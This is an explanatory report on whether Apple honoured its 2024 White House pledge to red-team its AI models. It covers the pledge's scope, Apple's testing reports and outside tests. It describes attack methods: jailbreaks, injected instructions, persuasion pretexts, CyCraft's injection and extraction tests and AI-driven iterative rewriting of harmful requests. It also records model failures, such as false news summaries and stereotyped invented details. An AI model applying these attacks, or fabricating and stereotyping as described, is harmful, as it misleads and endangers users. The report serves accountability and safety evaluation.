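# Whether Apple kept its White House pledge to red-team its AI models before release

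## What Apple promised in July 2024 and which models the promise covers

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises that 16 technology companies made to the Biden administration between July 2023 and July 2024. The first is to red-team new AI models. Apple signed last, on 26 July 2024, some weeks after announcing Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in its operating systems. Two of Apple's own language models, the Apple Foundation Models (AFM), power much of Apple Intelligence. AFM-on-device, with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), runs on the phone or computer, and the larger AFM-server runs on Apple's servers. Whether Apple kept the red-teaming commitment depends on what its testers did, what exactly the company promised, and which models the promise covers. The last two are hard to determine.

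Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model produce harmful or forbidden output, in order to find its weaknesses. A tester might present a request for weapon-making instructions as fiction, or hide an instruction inside an email that the model has to summarize, to see whether the model complies. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, defines the term a little more broadly, to include adversarial testing of a system's security as well as its safety. In a technical report published three days after signing the pledge, Apple uses the term for attempts to draw out answers that break its safety policy, or harmful answers that no policy yet covers. These definitions are similar enough that people can disagree about Apple's record without disagreeing about what red-teaming means.

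Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined on its own ten months later. Besides red-teaming, the signatories promised to share safety information, guard unreleased models against theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on their models, research societal risks, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

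The White House announced Apple's signature in one sentence of *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), a long fact sheet about federal agencies' work on AI. In Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant*, Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, explained the timing by calling the signing "a natural outgrowth" of Apple's product launch in June. Neither the fact sheet nor the Tech Brew article quotes anyone from Apple, and neither does Gardner's (2024) Bloomberg report, *Apple to adopt voluntary AI safeguards established by Biden*, or FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*. All four accounts rely on the White House's word that Apple agreed, and none includes a statement from Apple about how it understood the commitments.

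### The red-teaming commitment, clause by clause

The White House issued two versions of the commitments. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 accepted the text in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The administration revised that text for the September round and issued it as *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Most of the red-teaming commitment is the same in both versions.

The pledge opens with a promise of "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. A company's own staff cannot satisfy this alone. Hired testers with no special knowledge probably can't either, because the signatories also promise a detailed testing regime that draws on "independent domain experts". A university virologist who probes what a model knows about pathogens is one example of such an expert.

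The red-teaming has to cover "all major public releases of new models within scope". A company must therefore test every major new model that qualifies, not just those in its first AI product. Minor updates seem to be exempt.

In designing the regime, signatories are to give significant attention to five risk areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model making it easier to develop or acquire a weapon;
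- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- tool use and interaction with other systems, such as a model operating physical machinery;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself, or "self-replicate";
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

In the July version, this list has no exceptions. The September version says the areas need attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This condition matters a good deal for Apple, which built its models to rewrite text, summarize notifications, draw playful pictures and take actions inside apps. Apple could argue that a small model for shortening emails cannot copy itself or give anyone real help with a nerve agent.

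That is a fair argument for AFM-on-device, but it does not apply to every area or every model. Taking actions inside apps is tool use, and bias is relevant to a system that summarizes messages about people. Apple's wider family of models includes one that writes code in Xcode, its software for programmers, so the cyber area is relevant too. In 2025 Apple also gave app developers direct access to the on-device model (*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, 2025), so it no longer chose every use case itself. And a company can hardly know that a model's capabilities make a risk irrelevant unless somebody has at least briefly tested those capabilities.

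Neither version of the red-teaming commitment contains the words "before release". That timing comes from a September 2023 fact sheet, in which the White House described the same promise as internal and external security testing of AI systems "before their release", partly by independent experts. The preface to the July text also refers to a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public. A company that did all its red-teaming after launch might therefore satisfy the commitment's wording, but it would not serve its obvious purpose and would contradict the administration's account of what companies had agreed to.

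The commitments contain two duties to publish. The first commitment, on red-teaming, calls for signatories to disclose their red-teaming procedures, while the sixth, on public reporting, calls for a report on every significant new model in scope, including the results of adversarial testing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025), a study that scored all 16 signatories on public evidence, treats the sixth commitment as the only one that obliges companies to publish. That is nearly right, since the procedures are also supposed to appear in the reports required by the sixth commitment. A company that red-teamed thoroughly but published none of the results would therefore break the sixth commitment while keeping the core of the first.

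The fourth commitment, on rewards for people who report flaws, is based on the premise that AI systems may still have weaknesses "even after robust red-teaming". So if an outsider breaks a released Apple model, that alone does not show that Apple skipped its tests.

### Which Apple models are in scope

All of this applies only to models "within scope". The two versions differ so much on scope that whether Apple promised anything depends almost entirely on which version is used.

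The July version covers only generative models that are more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. The White House listed OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of that frontier, with DALL-E 2 for images. Apple's models have not reached it. In Apple's own 2024 comparison, human graders preferred GPT-4's answers to AFM-server's more often than the reverse, and on Arena Hard, one of the benchmarks Apple reported, AFM-server scored 35.5 against GPT-4's 78.0. AFM-server beat GPT-4 on a test of tool use, but the clause is about overall power. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence is efficient but its intelligence is average* put AFM-server level with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

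Apple's next generation of models, from 2025, still trailed well behind OpenAI's GPT-4o in Apple's own evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Apple's new AI benchmarks show its models still lag behind leaders*. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports outside tests of Apple's server model on standard multiple-choice benchmarks. The model's scores were noticeably lower than those Apple had published, and even further below those of the leading models. Under the July version, the red-teaming commitment would therefore have applied to neither generation.

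The September version covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company", rather than the most advanced in the industry. Under this text, each new Apple flagship model counts, regardless of how far Apple is behind the frontier.

The public record does not settle which text Apple signed. The July 2024 fact sheet refers only to "the voluntary commitments" that 15 companies had already made, a number that includes both rounds and therefore both texts. The fact sheet links to many documents, but not to a text of the commitments. Crouse (2024), in *Apple Joins Voluntary U.S. Government Commitment to AI Safety*, dates the commitments Apple joined to September 2023. This is weak evidence that Apple signed the September text, because Crouse also says the commitments were first announced that month, when the first announcement was actually two months earlier.

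Apple still more likely signed the September version. It was the newer text, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a modification of the scope, which suggests that later signatories would get the modified form. Under the July version, Apple would have promised to red-team models that it did not have and showed no sign of building, which would have made that part of the pledge nearly meaningless. It seems more reasonable to hold Apple to the version under which it promised something, though both sides may have been content with an empty promise.

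Even so, the September wording, read strictly, covers only a model more powerful than any Apple has made so far. AFM-on-device is weaker than AFM-server, so the model that runs on people's phones would fall outside it. It is also unclear whether the wording covers image generators. The July text gave them their own benchmark, but the September text ranks all models by overall power, and it is hard to say whether an image model is more powerful overall than a language model. ChatGPT, which Apple built into its voice assistant Siri, is a clearer case because the models behind it are OpenAI's releases, and OpenAI made its own commitment in July 2023.

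The first generation of AFM-server is the hardest model to classify. Apple (2024) described it publicly in June, before signing. According to Crouse, developers could try a beta of Apple Intelligence in the week after the signing, and ordinary users would have to wait until October. If "current" means current on the day of signing, AFM-server was already Apple's most advanced model, and the commitment would cover only models more advanced than it, starting with its successor. If the date of public release counts instead, AFM-server was new in October 2024 and the commitment covered it.

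The word "produced" supports the narrow reading, whereas the July text refers to "released" models. Most other evidence supports the broad reading. The duty applies to public releases, the White House linked Apple's signature to this launch, and Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model as of 31 December 2024, which in effect counts the 2024 generation. The broad reading is better, though Apple could still argue for the narrow one. The same doubt does not apply to the 2025 server model, as long as it is more powerful overall than the one it replaced, as a new generation normally is.

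### Legal force and duration

The commitments included no way to force Apple to keep its promise. Davis Wright Tremaine found no terms on enforcement or compliance in the July 2023 announcement, and Gardner reported on the day Apple signed that the guidelines were not enforceable. The White House also set up no way to monitor what companies did, which Wang and colleagues consider a basic design flaw.

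The one indirect way to enforce the pledge is through the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which can act against unfair and deceptive business practices. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the agency has previously treated broken public promises as unfair or deceptive. Such a case might be harder to bring against Apple than against most companies because the July 2024 announcement came from the White House, not from Apple.

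The promise has no fixed end date. In both versions, the companies intend the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not specify whose regulations count or who decides whether they are similar enough. Wang and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of mandatory rules, but it is unclear from the commitments whether a European law could release an American company from a promise to the White House.

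The change of administration did not end the commitments. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 built on them, and the government rescinded that order in January 2025. But the first two rounds of commitments came before the order, and their duration never depended on it. Wang and colleagues state that the commitments "were not undone". At least one other signatory has taken the same view. When Anthropic deleted the commitments from its website in early 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honor them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Apple's promise is therefore best treated as still standing, and as covering the 2025 models and, more arguably, those of 2024.

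Whether Apple kept the pledge depends on the answers to four questions. Apple may have done more on each of them than it has made public, so a lack of published evidence does not prove a breach.

1. Did Apple red-team its models internally?
2. Did it also use outside experts, independent of the company and knowledgeable about the risks in question?
3. Did the tests cover the five named risk areas, at least where they were relevant to the model?
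4. Did the testing take place before release?

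## What Apple's own reports say about its testing

By its own account, Apple was red-teaming its models before it signed the pledge. When it announced Apple Intelligence in June 2024, Apple (2024) wrote that it was doing both manual and automatic red-teaming "with internal and external teams". The White House announced Apple's signature about six weeks later. The pledge may still have obliged Apple to continue or extend this testing.

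Apple described its safety testing most fully in its July 2024 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. A year later it issued a second report under the same title, with less detail. For the models it released in 2026, the main source is a blog post with one sentence about red-teaming.

### The procedure in 2024

Apple's testing starts from its safety taxonomy, an internal list of kinds of harmful or sensitive content. In July 2024 the list had 12 main categories and 51 subcategories. Apple named five of the 12:

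- hate speech, stereotypes and slurs;
- discrimination, marginalization and exclusion;
- illegal activities;
- adult sexual material;
- graphic violence.

It left the other seven categories unnamed and did not list the subcategories.

Apple writes a separate policy for each feature rather than automatically forbidding everything on the list. It allows more in features that work on the user's own text than in those that invent content. For example, a tool for proofreading a crime novel must allow some violence. Academics, AI ethicists, lawyers and trust-and-safety specialists, some of them from outside the company, contributed to these policies. They are the closest the 2024 report comes to the independent experts that the pledge requires, but they advised Apple on what counts as harm, and Apple does not say that any of them attacked a model.

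The basic task for a human red-teamer has five steps:

1. Apple assigns the tester a category from the taxonomy and one or more types of attack.
2. The tester writes a prompt that uses the attack to try to draw out content from that category.
3. If the model does not produce such content, the tester may continue the conversation for a fixed number of turns.
4. The tester rates how harmful the model's output is and lists any taxonomy categories it falls into.
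5. The tester records how confident they are in their ratings.

The attacks include jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model is processing) and persuasion techniques. They also include language that models tend to handle badly, such as slang, emojis, typos and switching between languages. To test "illegal activities" with "persuasion", for example, a tester might pose as a locksmith's apprentice and gradually steer the conversation toward breaking into a stranger's house.

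Apple also uses automated red-teaming, which can use language models to look for gaps that people would not think of. It red-teams individual features under guidelines specific to each. For summaries of emails, messages and notifications, Apple reported that the model avoided amplifying sensitive content in over 99% of adversarial examples, but did not say how many examples it tested.

The 2024 report describes one specific weakness. AFM-on-device tended to follow instructions or answer questions in a text instead of summarizing it. The larger AFM-server did not have this problem, so Apple used it to write correct summaries of many such texts and added them to AFM-on-device's training data. Apple does not say whether red-teamers found the flaw, but red-teaming looks for flaws of this kind.

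Apple almost certainly did some of this red-teaming before release, since it published its description of the work months before the public launch. Apple also says that the results shape its policies and its safety test sets, which "can influence design, engineering, and shipping readiness decisions". That claim would make little sense if the testing came after launch, though Apple gives no example of a feature that it delayed or changed as a result.

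It is harder to tell who the outside testers were. Apple says it used "internal and external crowds". In the AI industry, a crowd usually means a pool of paid workers who write prompts and label data, and Apple's precautions fit that reading. Apple made participation voluntary, strictly limited each person's weekly hours, and provided health and well-being resources around the clock. These steps make more sense for people who spend many hours provoking a model into producing disturbing text than for a biosecurity specialist on a short contract, though Apple's wording does not exclude specialists.

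Apple gives more detail about the people who graded its summaries than about its red-teamers. The graders, whose criteria included harmfulness, were full-time employees and needed a bachelor's degree in a writing-related discipline. Apple describes no comparable requirement for red-teamers. External red-teaming took place in 2024, but the public record does not show that any of it was the expert red-teaming the pledge describes.

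### What the violation rates can show

Apple also measured safety with a fixed set of over a thousand adversarial prompts covering harmful content, sensitive topics and factuality. Human graders judged answers from Apple's models and ten rivals against Apple's safety policy. The violation rate is the share of answers they judged to violate the policy.

| Smaller models | Violation rate | Larger models | Violation rate |
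|---|---|---|---|
| AFM-on-device | 7.5% | AFM-server | 6.3% |
| Gemma-7B (Google) | 13.6% | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 22.6% |
| Gemma-2B (Google) | 13.9% | Llama-3-70B (Meta) | 27.9% |
| Llama-3-8B (Meta) | 21.8% | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 28.8% |
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 24.4% | DBRX-Instruct (Databricks) | 43.7% |
| Mistral-7B (Mistral) | 51.3% | Mixtral-8x22B (Mistral) | 47.5% |

Graders also compared answers to these prompts side by side, without knowing which model wrote each one. AFM-server won 59% to 67% of its comparisons with each rival and lost at most 11%. AFM-on-device won 43% to 71% and lost at most 16%.

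With about a thousand prompts, the random error on Apple's rates is roughly 1.5 percentage points either way. The difference between Apple's own two models could therefore be due to chance, but Apple's lead over every rival is much too large for that. The serious doubts are about what the test measured.

Apple wrote the policy and then trained its models to follow it. Over 10% of the data in the later stage of training was adversarial or concerned safety or sensitive topics. OpenAI, Google and Meta trained their models to follow their own rules, so an answer on a controversial subject could satisfy OpenAI's policy and still violate Apple's. In the table, Gemma-2B, a tiny model, has less than half the violation rate of GPT-4, and GPT-4 does worse than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The test may have partly measured how willing a model was to discuss touchy subjects at all. That seems at least as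 likely as Gemma-2B really being that much harder to misuse.

The test also combined quite different failures into one number. A false statement and a set of instructions for a crime could both count as violations. Apple gives no breakdown by category, so nobody outside the company can tell which kind makes up most of AFM-server's 6.3%.

Apple removed the "easy" prompts, those that had consistently produced low-harm answers across different versions of its model. On its own, this makes Apple's rate of harmful answers higher than it would be on the full set, because it removes prompts that Apple's models would have passed and keeps those that had given some version trouble. Some of the removed prompts were also easy for rival models, but they weren't chosen for that reason.

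However, Apple had an advantage over its competitors because it ran safety evaluations throughout development, so its engineers could keep correcting the model on this sort of prompt until the final version did well. Apple says it kept the prompts from its general quality test out of the training data, but it does not say the same about the safety set. The published information is not enough to tell which of the two effects was larger.

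Apple also tested something slightly different from what it shipped. It says it evaluated its models at 16-bit precision, but the version of AFM-on-device that runs on phones is compressed to an average of 3.7 bits per parameter. Compression might weaken safety training somewhat, but Apple Intelligence also uses guardrail models, which screen the main model's inputs and outputs and should catch some bad answers. Apple does not say whether the guardrail models were on during the test.

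Red-teaming results can depend on the choice of judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,040 responses from two Llama models under the same attack and had eight automated evaluators judge them. The share judged harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. One evaluator rated the newer Llama as clearly more vulnerable, while another rated the older one as more vulnerable, though that gap could have been chance. A human annotator found little difference between the two models. All eight evaluators agreed on a much larger contrast, between this attack and a far more powerful one.

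Apple used human graders, so the parallel is loose, but it suggests that AFM-server's lead of more than 22 points over GPT-4 would be more likely to hold under a different criterion than AFM-on-device's six-point lead over Gemma-7B. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state the criterion of harm they apply. Apple has not published its safety policy or its prompts, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

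In June 2024, Apple acknowledged "the limitation of our safety benchmark" and gave it as a reason for continuing to red-team. The violation rates are good evidence that Apple tested its models adversarially and on a reasonable scale, but weaker evidence that those models were safer than others. Apple has never reported how often its red-teamers succeeded, so the rates are not results of the red-teaming itself.

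### Less detail in 2025

Apple's second report covers more capable models, which understand images, support 16 languages and call outside tools. These capabilities give attackers more ways to exploit the models, but Apple published less about its safety testing than it had the year before.

| | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety taxonomy | 12 categories, 51 subcategories | 6 categories, 58 subcategories |
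| Human red-teaming | Whole models and single features, with the task described | Features, to find risks unique to each locale, with no description of the task |
| Automated red-teaming | Yes | No mention |
| People from outside | "External crowds" of red-teamers; experts who advised on policy | External human evaluators; legal, language and cultural experts |
| Timing | Results can affect decisions on shipping | Assessment "prior to deployment" |
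| Safety test set | Over a thousand adversarial prompts | Sets for tasks such as summarization and brainstorming, size not given |
| Violation rates | Two Apple models and ten rivals | None |

The 2025 report is clearer about when testing took place. Apple states that it assessed both the models and every feature that uses them before deployment, which the earlier report only implied.

The later report gives less information about outside red-teaming than the 2024 one. Apple says that it combined "internal and external human evaluation" with automatic grading, but evaluation is broader than red-teaming, since a person can grade answers to a ready-made list of prompts without trying to break the model. Apple uses the term "red teaming" only for its work on features in different locales, and it does not say who did that work. Apple may well have kept the 2024 procedure without describing it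 again, but the public would have to take that on trust.

Brevity is a weaker excuse for leaving out the violation rates. Apple says it compared the safety of its models with that of external models, so it presumably has the numbers. The same report includes detailed comparisons of answer quality with rivals, some of which Apple lost.

Apple's work on locales still has some value. Apple built safety test sets for different languages with machine translation and synthetic data, then had native speakers refine them. A word that is harmless in one country can be a slur in another, and a test written in California would probably miss it. When Apple finds such a term, it may add it to a list for special handling, so that the word triggers a warning in the writing tools or stops the system from generating a custom emoji. This work is relevant to the pledge's concern with bias and discrimination,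 and "Algorithmic Biases and Stereotypes" is one of the taxonomy areas Apple named in 2025.

The change from 12 categories to six probably means little. The number of subcategories went up, and without the full lists nobody can tell whether Apple's testers covered more or less than before.

### The 2026 models built with Google

In June 2026 Apple announced its third generation of models, a set of five "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on Apple's devices. The larger, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion parameters, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time. The other three run on servers. One creates and edits images, and the most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses tools on its own.

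Accounts of Google's part differ in emphasis. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, all five models are distilled from unspecified Gemini models, meaning they learned from the larger models' outputs. *Apple Foundation Models in appleOS 27* (2026) reports that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google deploys to its own customers.

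If Federighi is right, Apple cannot rely only on Google's testing of the public Gemini models. A distilled model may not keep the safety behavior of the original model, and further training can change that behavior. Apple also releases these models under its own name, which it does not do with ChatGPT, so Apple is responsible for red-teaming them, whatever testing Google may have done.

Apple wrote that it conducts "human red teaming refined by native speakers across our supported locales", but did not say who the testers were, whether Google or anyone else outside Apple took part, or whether they tested whole models or only features. It claimed "significant progress" in aligning the models with its principles for responsible AI but gave no figure, although the same post includes ratings for its synthetic voices (4.15 out of 5 for the new one, against 3.87 for the old one).

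Apple promised a technical report "later this summer" but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, although the models reached users in the fall. Simon (2026) investigated AFM 3 Core Advanced in late October for *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* and found that what Apple had said about what the model is, who made it and what it is used for fit into three sentences. Apple posted a second version of its 2024 report in May 2026, but the file is the same size as the original and covers the old models.

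AFM 3 Cloud Pro is the most powerful model Apple has announced, so it is the one the pledge most clearly covers. Apple has said far less about testing this model than about testing the much weaker models of 2024.

### What Apple has left out

Apple does not say in any of these publications how many red-teamers it used or how many hours they worked, and it names no outside experts or testing firms. It also reports no tests for biological, chemical or radiological risks, for cyberattack skills, or for a model's ability to copy itself.

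Apple may have run such tests without mentioning them. "Illegal activities" could easily include a subcategory for weapons, in which case some red-teamers will have asked for help making them. But the procedure Apple describes is designed to find forbidden content, and several of the pledge's risk areas concern a model's abilities, such as finding a flaw in software or copying itself to another machine. Testing those abilities requires giving the model tools and time, so a tester who fills in a harm rating after a few turns of conversation will not detect them.

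The 2024 report discusses malicious code in describing how Apple tested its models' programming. Apple ran the code the models wrote in a sealed environment with no internet access. This protected Apple's own systems, but it did not test whether a criminal could use the models to attack other people's systems.

Crowd workers are also limited in how well they can judge technical answers. Wan and colleagues noticed this while labeling responses for their own study. An annotator who can program can judge whether a snippet of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Similarly, a worker without training in biology can see that a model has refused to explain how to culture a pathogen, but if the model does answer, the worker cannot tell whether the instructions are dangerous or nonsense.

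## What outsiders found in Apple's released models

Outsiders cannot rerun Apple's safety tests, but they can test the released models. At first they had to do this by hand, because Apple offered no way to automate it. Soumik, Hasan and Shahid (2025) did so in *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy*, which studied whether those tools could disguise the emotion in a message. Most of the outside evidence dates from after June 2025, when Apple opened the on-device model to developers. The main exception is a failure that ordinary users noticed on their phones.

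### The false news alerts

In December 2024, the week Apple Intelligence launched in the UK, an iPhone alert under the name of BBC News falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Apple's software had condensed three BBC stories into one notification and summarized the other two correctly, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. A few weeks earlier, a summary of New York Times alerts had apparently read "Netanyahu arrested" when the newspaper had reported only an arrest warrant, though the BBC could not verify the screenshot. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reported two more false alerts carrying the BBC's logo. One stated that Luke Littler had won a darts final that had not yet started, and the other that the tennis player Rafael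 Nadal had come out as gay.

Apple declined to comment at first. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, urged Apple to switch the feature off, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). Apple did not answer the BBC's complaint until January, when it promised an update to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. Critics thought this was far too little. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps on 16 January 2025, according to Axios' *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts after headline notification errors* (2025). BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple kept the summaries for other apps but put them in italics. Apple later switched the news summaries back on in a test version of iOS 26, according to heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*.

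These were errors of accuracy and fall outside the pledge's five risk areas. A false headline can harm society, but the pledge's examples of societal risk are bias and discrimination. The Nadal alert comes closest to these because it concerned a man's sexual orientation, but one such error does not establish a bias.

The alerts also do not show that Apple skipped its tests. Before launch, Apple tested whether notification summaries amplified sensitive content. A summary can pass that test and still be false, as the one about the darts final was.

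Tests also miss rare errors. If one summary in 100,000 contained a serious falsehood, a test of 1,000 summaries would have about a 1% chance of including one, while millions of phones would soon produce many. Nobody outside Apple knows the real rate. Users can report bad summaries, but when the BBC first complained, Apple had not said how many reports it had received.

Apple may also have known about the problem and launched anyway, which may be a bad decision but is a different failing from not looking for the problem. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told BBC News that, apart from human oversight, companies had no systematic way to guarantee that a model would never make things up.

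### Stereotypes in summaries

The suspension did not cover summaries of messages and emails. In February 2026 the nonprofit AI Forensics published a study of how Apple's on-device model summarizes text about people, and its results are much more relevant to the pledge. The researchers simulated such summaries with an app they built on Apple's developer interface.

In one experiment, outside researchers wrote 200 fictional news stories, made four versions of each with protagonists of different ethnicities, and had the model summarize every version ten times. The summaries mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity 53% of the time when the person was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. This gap could appear even if every summary was accurate, because it came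 from the model leaving out ethnicity more often for white protagonists.

In two other experiments, the model invented details. The researchers wrote more than 70,000 scenarios in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs, such as a surgeon and a nurse. A good summary would leave the pronoun ambiguous. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that 77% of the summaries assigned the pronoun to one of the two people, and that 67% of those assignments followed gender stereotypes, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing.

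The last experiment used 900 ambiguous scenarios about other traits, including religion, disability and sexual orientation. The model invented a connection in 15% of them, and 72% of those connections matched a stereotype. One scenario mentioned two clients, one of them gay, and did not specify which had tested positive in a medical test. The summary attributed the positive result to the gay client.

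AI Forensics repeated the analysis with Google's Gemma3-1B, which has about a third as many parameters as Apple's model but invented connections in only 6% of cases. The small size of Apple's model therefore does not explain the whole problem. The connections Gemma invented also matched stereotypes less often, at 59%, but there were so few of them that this difference could be due to chance.

AppleInsider objects that the scenarios were artificial and that real messages may seldom contain such ambiguous pronouns. AI Forensics acknowledges both points. Apple also tunes its models for summarizing notifications, so the version developers can use may behave somewhat differently from the one that writes lock-screen summaries. These are good reasons not to conclude that 15% of real summaries contain an invention. They matter less for judging Apple's testing, because red-teamers are supposed to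 construct awkward cases that ordinary users rarely produce.

The frequency of these errors also makes them harder to excuse than the false news alerts. If a model fails on 15% of a certain kind of prompt, a tester who tries 30 such prompts has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. So either Apple's testers did not try this kind of prompt on this model, or they saw the problem and Apple released the model without fully fixing it. This is the best outside evidence of a weakness in one of the pledge's risk areas, though it does not prove that Apple did no testing for bias. Neither AppleInsider nor The Decoder reports any response from Apple.

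### Attacks on the on-device model

The most direct outside test of Apple's safeguards comes from CyCraft, a Taiwanese company that sells AI security products. CyCraft's *A First Look* describes tests that it ran in June 2025 on the first beta of macOS 26, so Apple had time to change the model before release. CyCraft tested the model together with its guardrail filters. It used three sets of prompts and gave higher scores for better resistance:

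| Test | Prompts | Apple on-device | GPT-4.1-nano (OpenAI) | Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks: getting harmful answers | 2,280 | 99.5% | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Prompt injection: overriding the developer's rules | 196 | 70.4% | 69.5% | 55.1% |
| Prompt extraction: revealing the developer's hidden instructions | 300 | 75.9% | 51.7% | 44.1% |

CyCraft, a security vendor, has some interest in finding problems, so the good jailbreak score is fairly credible. Apple's guardrails account for much of that score, because they blocked most attacks before the model wrote anything. CyCraft describes no such filter on the rival models, so the comparison is between Apple's product and other companies' models. The injection score is much less impressive. About 58 of the 196 attempts succeeded, and Apple's lead over GPT-4.1-nano was about two prompts.

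CyCraft then had another AI model repeatedly rewrite each of 50 harmful requests in response to the Apple model's answers. Most of the attacks still failed, but 13 drew out technical detail that CyCraft's reviewers thought an attacker could use, though they called these answers "not overtly harmful". CyCraft describes two of the answers. One concerned breaking into computer networks, which falls under the pledge's cyber risk area, and the other concerned counterfeit goods, a misuse outside the pledge's five areas. CyCraft does not report testing the instructions, so it is unclear how much they would help a real attacker. It also reports no response from Apple.

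It would be easy to read too much into the 99.5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the research arm of the security firm APIsec, works out how much a test without any failures should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at some worrying rate *p* or at half that rate. If *n* independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds that the worrying rate is the true one should be multiplied by

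((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^*n*

Even if Apple's model had passed all 2,280 jailbreak prompts, the strength of that evidence would depend heavily on what failure rate is considered worrying. The odds that the model fails one time in 100 would drop almost to zero. For one in 1,000 they would drop to about a third, and for one in 100,000 by only about 1%. The prompts came from existing research collections and some probably resemble each other, which would make the evidence weaker.

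A high score is therefore good evidence that common attacks seldom work, but almost no evidence about rare, catastrophic answers, such as usable help with a biological weapon. CyCraft also does not break its scores down by subject, so they don't show whether the prompts covered biological, chemical or radiological risks. Its tests did not measure whether the model could copy itself.

Kaur points out that a reproduced failure, unlike a clean result, can establish that the model is capable of producing the harmful output. It is still weak evidence of how the developer tested, because Apple's red-teamers might have found the same weakness in the beta and reported it the same week.

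### The server model

Apple gives outsiders no general access to its server model, and for a long time only Apple had published benchmark results for it. Between December 2025 and March 2026, a team from the Hasso Plattner Institute and TU Darmstadt tested the model for *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. Their benchmarks included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, which Apple had also used.

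The model scored below Apple's figures when the team first showed it five sample questions with answers, as Apple did in 2024. When the team instead asked it to reason step by step, its score fell between those Apple published in 2024 and 2025. Apple did not state which method it used in 2025, and the team suspects that differences in configuration and setup explain most of the gap. Apple's capability figures therefore look roughly right, though the check was not exact.

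The team did not test the models for harmful answers, and no outside group seems to have reproduced the violation rates that Apple published in 2024. Apple reported its exam results fairly accurately, but that is only a slight reason to trust its safety results.

The study contains some evidence on the pledge's risk areas. On a harder version of the exam, the model tended to give several answers at once to questions on biology and health. In chemistry, physics and engineering, it often reasoned in endless loops or wrote garbled answers. This fits the argument that a model of this quality would be little help to someone making a weapon, but the exam didn't test that, and a model that fails many exam questions can still give dangerous information.

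The team also tested for racial bias by giving the model identical résumés under names associated with different groups. The model refused to choose between them, and when the researchers forced it to, it always picked the first résumé in the list, whatever the name. This is better than choosing by race, but it is not an assessment of the candidates. The result does not contradict AI Forensics' findings, which came from a different model and a different task.

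All of these tests predate the models that Apple built with Google and released in the fall of 2026. MacLennan (2026), in *Comms With Siri AI & Apple Intelligence*, put the new Siri through 33 tests, mostly real communications tasks that a press officer might do. Sixteen worked the first time, 11 worked partly and six failed. MacLennan's tests measured usefulness and accuracy, not whether the new models resist misuse.

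### The contractors who grade Apple's models

Apple mentions outside evaluators without describing them, but press reports give a partial picture. In September 2025 Politico reported that about 200 people in Barcelona were labeling data and grading output for Apple's AI at the contractor TransPerfect, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes around DEI*. Politico had seen two versions of their guidelines, one in use from 2024 and one from March 2025. The March 2025 version added diversity policies, vaccines and elections to the list of sensitive topics and removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism".

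Apple called claims that it had changed its approach "completely false" but did not deny the specific edits. AppleInsider considers them routine updates and notes that the new version still described discrimination as harmful. Whether or not they were routine, such edits can change what graders count as a bad answer, so violation rates from different years might not be comparable even if Apple published them.

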